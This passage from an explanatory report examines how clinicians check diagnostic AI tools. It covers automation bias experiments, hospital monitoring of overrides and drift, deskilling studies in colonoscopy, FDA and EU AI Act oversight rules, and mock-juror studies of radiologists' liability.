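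Confidence can also rise without a matching gain in accuracy. In the main part of the insulin experiment, clinicians handled 40 cases alone, then with the AI's dose, and then with the dose and the real explanation. Their average confidence on a ten-point scale rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49. Their average error fell from 1.14 units of insulin to 1.01 and then to 0.89, but the second drop, when the explanation was added, was not statistically significant. Practice may explain part of both trends, because the clinicians all went through the three conditions in the same order and saw the same cases each time.

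Ratings are still worth collecting, because staff won't use a tool they dislike. Ratings help a hospital predict how often clinicians will open a display, but not whether they will catch the AI's errors.

### Whether clinicians learn from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports discouraging results from two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. The experiments tested something close to the possibility, left open in the first section, that clinicians learn a tool's weaknesses by using it every day.

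Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug's effect was the same in both groups. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

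| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

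In the second experiment, the physicians gave a useless drug to most of the "highly sensitive" patients and concluded that it worked. Treating so many of them made it harder to see that the drug had no effect. A typical physician treated about 23 of these 30 patients and saw about 16 recover, but saw only about 5 recoveries among the 7 left untreated. Sixteen recoveries make the drug seem effective unless the physician compares the recovery rates, which were about 70% in both groups.

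In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, even though the labels carried no information. Physicians who gave higher ratings did not follow the labels significantly more than the others, which is another reason not to use such ratings to measure reliance.

The physicians had some excuse, because they knew nothing about the disease, had not been told whether the AI had been validated, and, as doctors, had good reason to follow established classifications. The researchers recruited them online and relied on self-reports that they were doctors. A radiologist who sees an outline around a healthy rib also has relevant knowledge that these physicians lacked. But the physicians received immediate and complete feedback, whereas a radiologist may not learn for months, if ever, that a film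 was misread.

### Monitoring a tool in use

If individual clinicians can't reliably notice a tool's failures from experience, the hospital has to look for them in its records. For every case, the software should log the AI's output and version, the clinician's final answer and any earlier one, and the time the clinician spent.

An *override* is a final answer that differs from the AI's. The override rate alone is hard to interpret, because a low rate may mean that the tool is very good or that nobody is checking it. It is more useful when compared with the tool's error rate. If the tool is wrong on 10% of local cases and clinicians override 2% of its outputs, they leave at least 8 of every 10 errors uncorrected, even if every override is right.

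The log can't identify the cases where the clinician and the AI made the same error, because it shows only that they agreed. To find these errors, the hospital needs to draw a random sample of agreed cases and have another clinician read them without seeing either answer. If 300 such cases contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. A sample of that size is too small for rare diseases. If both missed a cancer in one of every 1,000 mammograms they called normal, a sample of 300 will probably include no missed cancers. To find those, the hospital has to link its records to later diagnoses and check what the AI and the radiologist originally concluded.

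*Drift* is a change in a tool's accuracy after its introduction, caused by changes in patients, scanners or software. For example, De Fauw and colleagues' system got nearly half of its referrals wrong on scans from an unfamiliar machine. A change in the share of films the tool flags is a simple early warning. If it normally flags 17% of 1,000 films a month, chance alone will move that figure by only about two points, so a month at 25% needs an explanation. The tool may still be accurate, since a wave of flu could also raise the figure. Running a fixed set of films with known diagnoses through the tool after every software update will show whether the software has changed. Checking that the tool still suits the patients and the scanner requires newly confirmed local cases.

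Clinicians' behaviour can also drift. If overrides and reading times fall month after month while the tool's accuracy stays stable, clinicians are probably checking less. The hospital could respond by giving them a set of past cases that includes the tool's known failures. *Do as AI say* proposes a library of such cases to show new users a tool's strengths and weaknesses, though how best to design one is an open question.

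### Loss of unaided skill

Clinicians who rely on a tool may also get worse at working without it. The main evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that began using AI to mark polyps in late 2021, with the AI active on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

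The doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

Critics doubt that lost skill is the explanation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also thinks three months is a short time for doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience to lose a skill, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

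Healthcare in Europe (2025) reports a detection rate of 25.3% on days when AI was used, which is lower than the unaided rate before the AI was introduced. Weaker unaided skill can't easily explain a low rate with AI, so the patients or the workload may have changed, although the difference could also be due to chance.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the patients in whom they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

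| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI's removal differed significantly from its rate before. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is uncertain enough that their rate could have fallen to about 23%, a drop almost as large as in the Polish study. The studies also measured different outcomes. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so both results could be right if doctors used to AI mainly overlook small growths.

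Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the findings. The doctors in their study had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore come from a habit of waiting for the AI's marks, which fades once doctors stop using it. If so, long-term skill would be less at risk, but this would not help a hospital that uses AI routinely, because its clinicians would be least vigilant whenever the tool failed or withheld its output.

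Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established remedy. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. A hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. Over 100 colonoscopies, one doctor's detection rate can change by nine percentage points by chance alone, so a department can use such an audit to spot a possible decline, but not to judge individual doctors fairly.

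## What regulators and courts expect of the clinician's check

Regulators, like hospitals, rely on clinicians to catch an AI's errors. In the United States, some software goes unregulated because clinicians can review its recommendations. EU law will require developers to make such review possible. If a patient is harmed, a jury may have to decide whether the clinician was careful enough.

### The US exemption

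The FDA regulates software intended for diagnosing disease as a medical device unless an exemption applies. In 2016, Congress exempted some *clinical decision support* software, which helps clinicians make decisions about individual patients. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the four conditions that a program must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
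2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently and not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition in effect replaces the FDA's check with the clinician's. If clinicians rarely catch an exempt program's errors, its recommendations may reach patients without any effective check.

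The first condition excludes nearly all the tools in the earlier sections from the exemption. A program has to meet all four conditions, so software that analyses an X-ray is a device however well it explains its output. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Its examples of devices include software that highlights abnormalities in an image and software that turns an image into a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

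The program that outlines the coughing man's lower right lung is therefore a device. A program that lists tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms, based on clinical guidelines, may be exempt, and so may one that works from the radiologist's written report. The FDA also counts a summary of an authorised detection tool's output as medical information, so an exempt program could base its advice on another AI's finding. A physician could then confirm that the advice follows from the finding "consolidation, right base" without noticing that the finding was wrong.

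Under the statute, published on GovInfo, the FDA can bring a type of exempt software back under regulation if its use is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The agency must consider whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice. It must also publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment.

### What the FDA asks a display to contain

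The guidance is not binding, but a developer who wants to meet the fourth condition will probably follow it. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the information it needs about the patient, with instructions for obtaining it and standards for its quality
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
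- relevant details about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

Only the last item helps a clinician check a particular recommendation. The FDA gives the example of software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. The software shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each treatment, so a doctor can compare each criterion with the patient. It also warns if expected information is missing from the record.

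In a contrasting example, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. It was trained on 100,000 cases from ten hospitals or clinics. The FDA treats it as a device because it doesn't disclose which information it uses, whether the development and validation cases were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

These examples combine two kinds of explanation that Fok and Weld would separate. An explanation that matches the patient to a guideline lets the doctor verify the advice, but a doctor can seldom tell whether a list of influential variables accurately describes the model. The FDA also says that some developers may need usability testing, but its recommendations do not include testing whether clinicians reject wrong advice.

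### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. The main change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA still considers that such software fails the third condition. The same policy can cover some risk scores, such as a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking and similar information, but not a program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

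The FDA's old policy seemed to require developers to offer a list of options even when only one made sense, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Experimental evidence gives little reason to restore that requirement. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were, if anything, more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 when that diagnosis headed a ranked list. Covington also points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", which creates a new uncertainty.

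The FDA also relaxed its expectations about disclosure. Developers can now summarise their method at a level of detail that suits the user, put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the clinician. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. They also ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if not properly validated. The FDA made the changes without seeking public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said they would cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

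Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device, though the FDA now bases this mainly on the fourth condition. It reasons that clinicians in a hurry are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that time pressure increases automation bias. Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the agency still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute.

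The FDA could answer the first objection by citing newer work, since many of the experiments described earlier found automation bias in clinicians. The evidence on urgency is weaker. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure made participants rely more on the AI but did not make them abandon correct answers more often. In any case, the FDA does not ban software for urgent decisions but reviews it, because it doubts that clinicians will have time to check it themselves.

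### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that clinicians be able to check "high-risk" diagnostic tools. This ability will not exempt a tool from regulation. A medical AI tool is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. This covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

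Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people whom a hospital assigns to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act explicitly calls automation bias
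- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The Act also requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately (*Article 13*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to the introductory text on the same site, the legislators' aim is for these organisations to understand how the system works and know its strengths and limitations. A developer could try to meet these duties with a heatmap, a tissue map, a written explanation or better instructions.

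Hospitals will have to wait for these protections because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in July 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in education or employment.

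Developers already have to comply with medical-device law, and from August 2028 they will also have to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission can waive particular AI Act requirements where device law imposes equivalent ones. The trade association MedTech Europe had campaigned for a single route through device law, and said in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it was disappointed with the result.

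In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to device law that would leave the AI Act applying to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A buyer signing a contract that runs past 2028 should check what happened to this proposal, or write the oversight requirements into the contract.

### Whether a duty to review produces a review

Both laws concern what clinicians are able to do. The experiments measured what they did, and the two often differ.

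| Legal requirement | What experiments found |
|---|---|
| The clinician can review the basis of a recommendation (US) | Step-by-step reasoning did not help radiologists reject GPT-4's wrong diagnoses |
| The overseer remains aware of automation bias (EU) | Physicians with 20 hours of AI training scored 14 points lower when half their cases came with wrong advice |
| The overseer can interpret the output (EU) | Heatmaps that exposed a model's bias did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy |
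| The overseer can override the output (EU) | Physicians free to ignore a language model still gave up about a third of the right answers it contradicted |

The awareness requirement is the weakest of these. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds it difficult to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a manual contains a warning about automation bias, but not that a radiologist remembers it when reading the eightieth film of the day. The analysis also argues that the Act's focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a developer doesn't control how many films a hospital expects each radiologist to read in an hour.

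Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, apart from some exceptions in policing and border control. The Act does not require an equivalent check for a cancer diagnosis.

There are good reasons for leaving medicine more flexible. The Act covers many kinds of system, and the European Commission's text ties oversight to each system's risks, autonomy and context. A second reading of every chest X-ray, at two minutes each, would take a radiologist more than three hours per 100 films and delay other patients. Oversight is also only one of several safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act separately covers accuracy, robustness, data quality and risk management, and that oversight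 is meant particularly for the risks that remain.

The right to override the AI is worth having even if clinicians use it badly, because no display can help a clinician who has to accept the AI's answer. But regulators could ask for more without prescribing a particular display. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a reader study that includes the tool's real errors would show how often clinicians do. The developer could report the share of clinicians' correct answers that became wrong after incorrect AI advice, which is much stronger evidence of oversight than a warning in a manual.

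### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the AI

Courts look at the clinician's check after it has failed. Malpractice cases that involve AI have few legal precedents, so researchers have turned to mock jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public hypothetical cases in which a radiologist was sued for missing an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports most of the results for a missed brain bleed, and Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports the last figure below.

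| What the mock jurors read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In a second case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had found, and 78.7% sided with the patient. Bettelheim reported these 2025 findings in November 2026. Bettelheim also reported that the American Medical Association called that month for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

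Bernstein thinks jurors punish disagreement with AI because people imagine that AI is always right, and that error rates correct this belief. This fits Bettelheim's report that fewer jurors ruled against the physician once they knew the error rate. It less obviously explains the third row of the table, where the AI had agreed with the radiologist, because learning that an AI is fallible should make its agreement a weaker defence. Perhaps jurors who learned that the AI seldom misses a bleed concluded that this one was very hard to see.

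In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the team then tested whether it matters if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how 282 mock jurors considered one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In both, the AI flagged the scan, the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, while in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

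Nearly 75% of the jurors found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53% after two. If the two groups were similar in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The claim about deference is hard to accept, because the radiologist who read the scan once had overruled the AI. A simpler explanation is that two readings look like more effort to jurors.

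The result gives hospitals a legal reason to prefer clinician-first reading, but it is not evidence that this order catches more bleeds, because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. Nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce liability when the AI has missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026). Real jurors might also decide differently, because they would hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

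### How liability encourages agreement

A radiologist who knows about these results has a reason to follow the AI's flag even when it looks wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that if radiologists disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong, it will be used against them. When a radiologist follows a flag they doubt, the patient faces anxiety and further tests.

Suppose an AI flags 1,000 brain scans that a radiologist believes are normal, and the radiologist is right about 995 of them. Ordering follow-up for everyone would find five bleeds and put 995 people through needless tests. If a missed bleed is 50 times as bad as a needless test, dismissing all the flags does as much harm as 250 needless tests, so it is better for patients overall. But the radiologist could face five lawsuits for dismissing the flags and probably none for ordering the tests. At that ratio,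 ordering the tests serves both the radiologist's legal interest and the patients' interest only when the chance of a bleed is above about 2%.

This is *defensive medicine*, and it can make a tool's false alarms harder to correct than a reader study suggests, because participants in such studies can't be sued. It could also mislead a hospital that monitors overrides, since a falling override rate may mean that radiologists worry more about lawsuits, not that they trust the tool more.

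Liability does little to encourage radiologists to look for what the AI missed. In the brain-bleed case, jurors were no harsher when the AI had also missed the bleed than when there was no AI. If real juries behave the same way, radiologists face less legal pressure on images the AI hasn't flagged than on those it has. Yet experiments in mammography suggest that readers most need to be more careful about cancers the AI leaves unmarked.

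### Dividing responsibility between clinician and AI

A natural response is to change who is responsible. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this in an online experiment with 96 licensed physicians. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, half easy and half difficult. For each case, physicians recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their own.

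The researchers randomly divided the physicians into four groups of 24. Three groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between the physician and the AI's developers, and saw related prompts during the cases. In the "dynamic" group, reminders about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
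|---|---|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% | – | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equally shared | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.040 |

The last column measures calibration on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Sharing responsibility equally made calibration significantly worse, while the dynamic version significantly improved it. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible had no measurable effect on accuracy or calibration. This is evidence against the idea that more liability makes physicians check more carefully. However, the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain, and nobody in the experiment faced a real lawsuit.

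Liu and Wu suggest that people in the equal group may have felt less personally responsible, but they did not measure this. It is also unclear why final accuracy differed by 22 points between the equal and dynamic groups when physicians in both revised their diagnoses about equally often. The published results do not separate the cases GPT-5.2 got right from those it got wrong. Separating them might have shown whether the dynamic group was better at choosing when to follow it.

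The dynamic reminder may have worked mainly because it was a well-timed nudge, much like Qazi and colleagues' traffic light, with the division of responsibility contributing little. If so, a hospital could use it without waiting for any change in the law. Liu and Wu acknowledge that the reminder might lose its effect as clinicians get used to it. It also appeared only when the physician's diagnosis differed from the AI's. If both had wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in the man with the cough, the software would have moved straight on to the next case.
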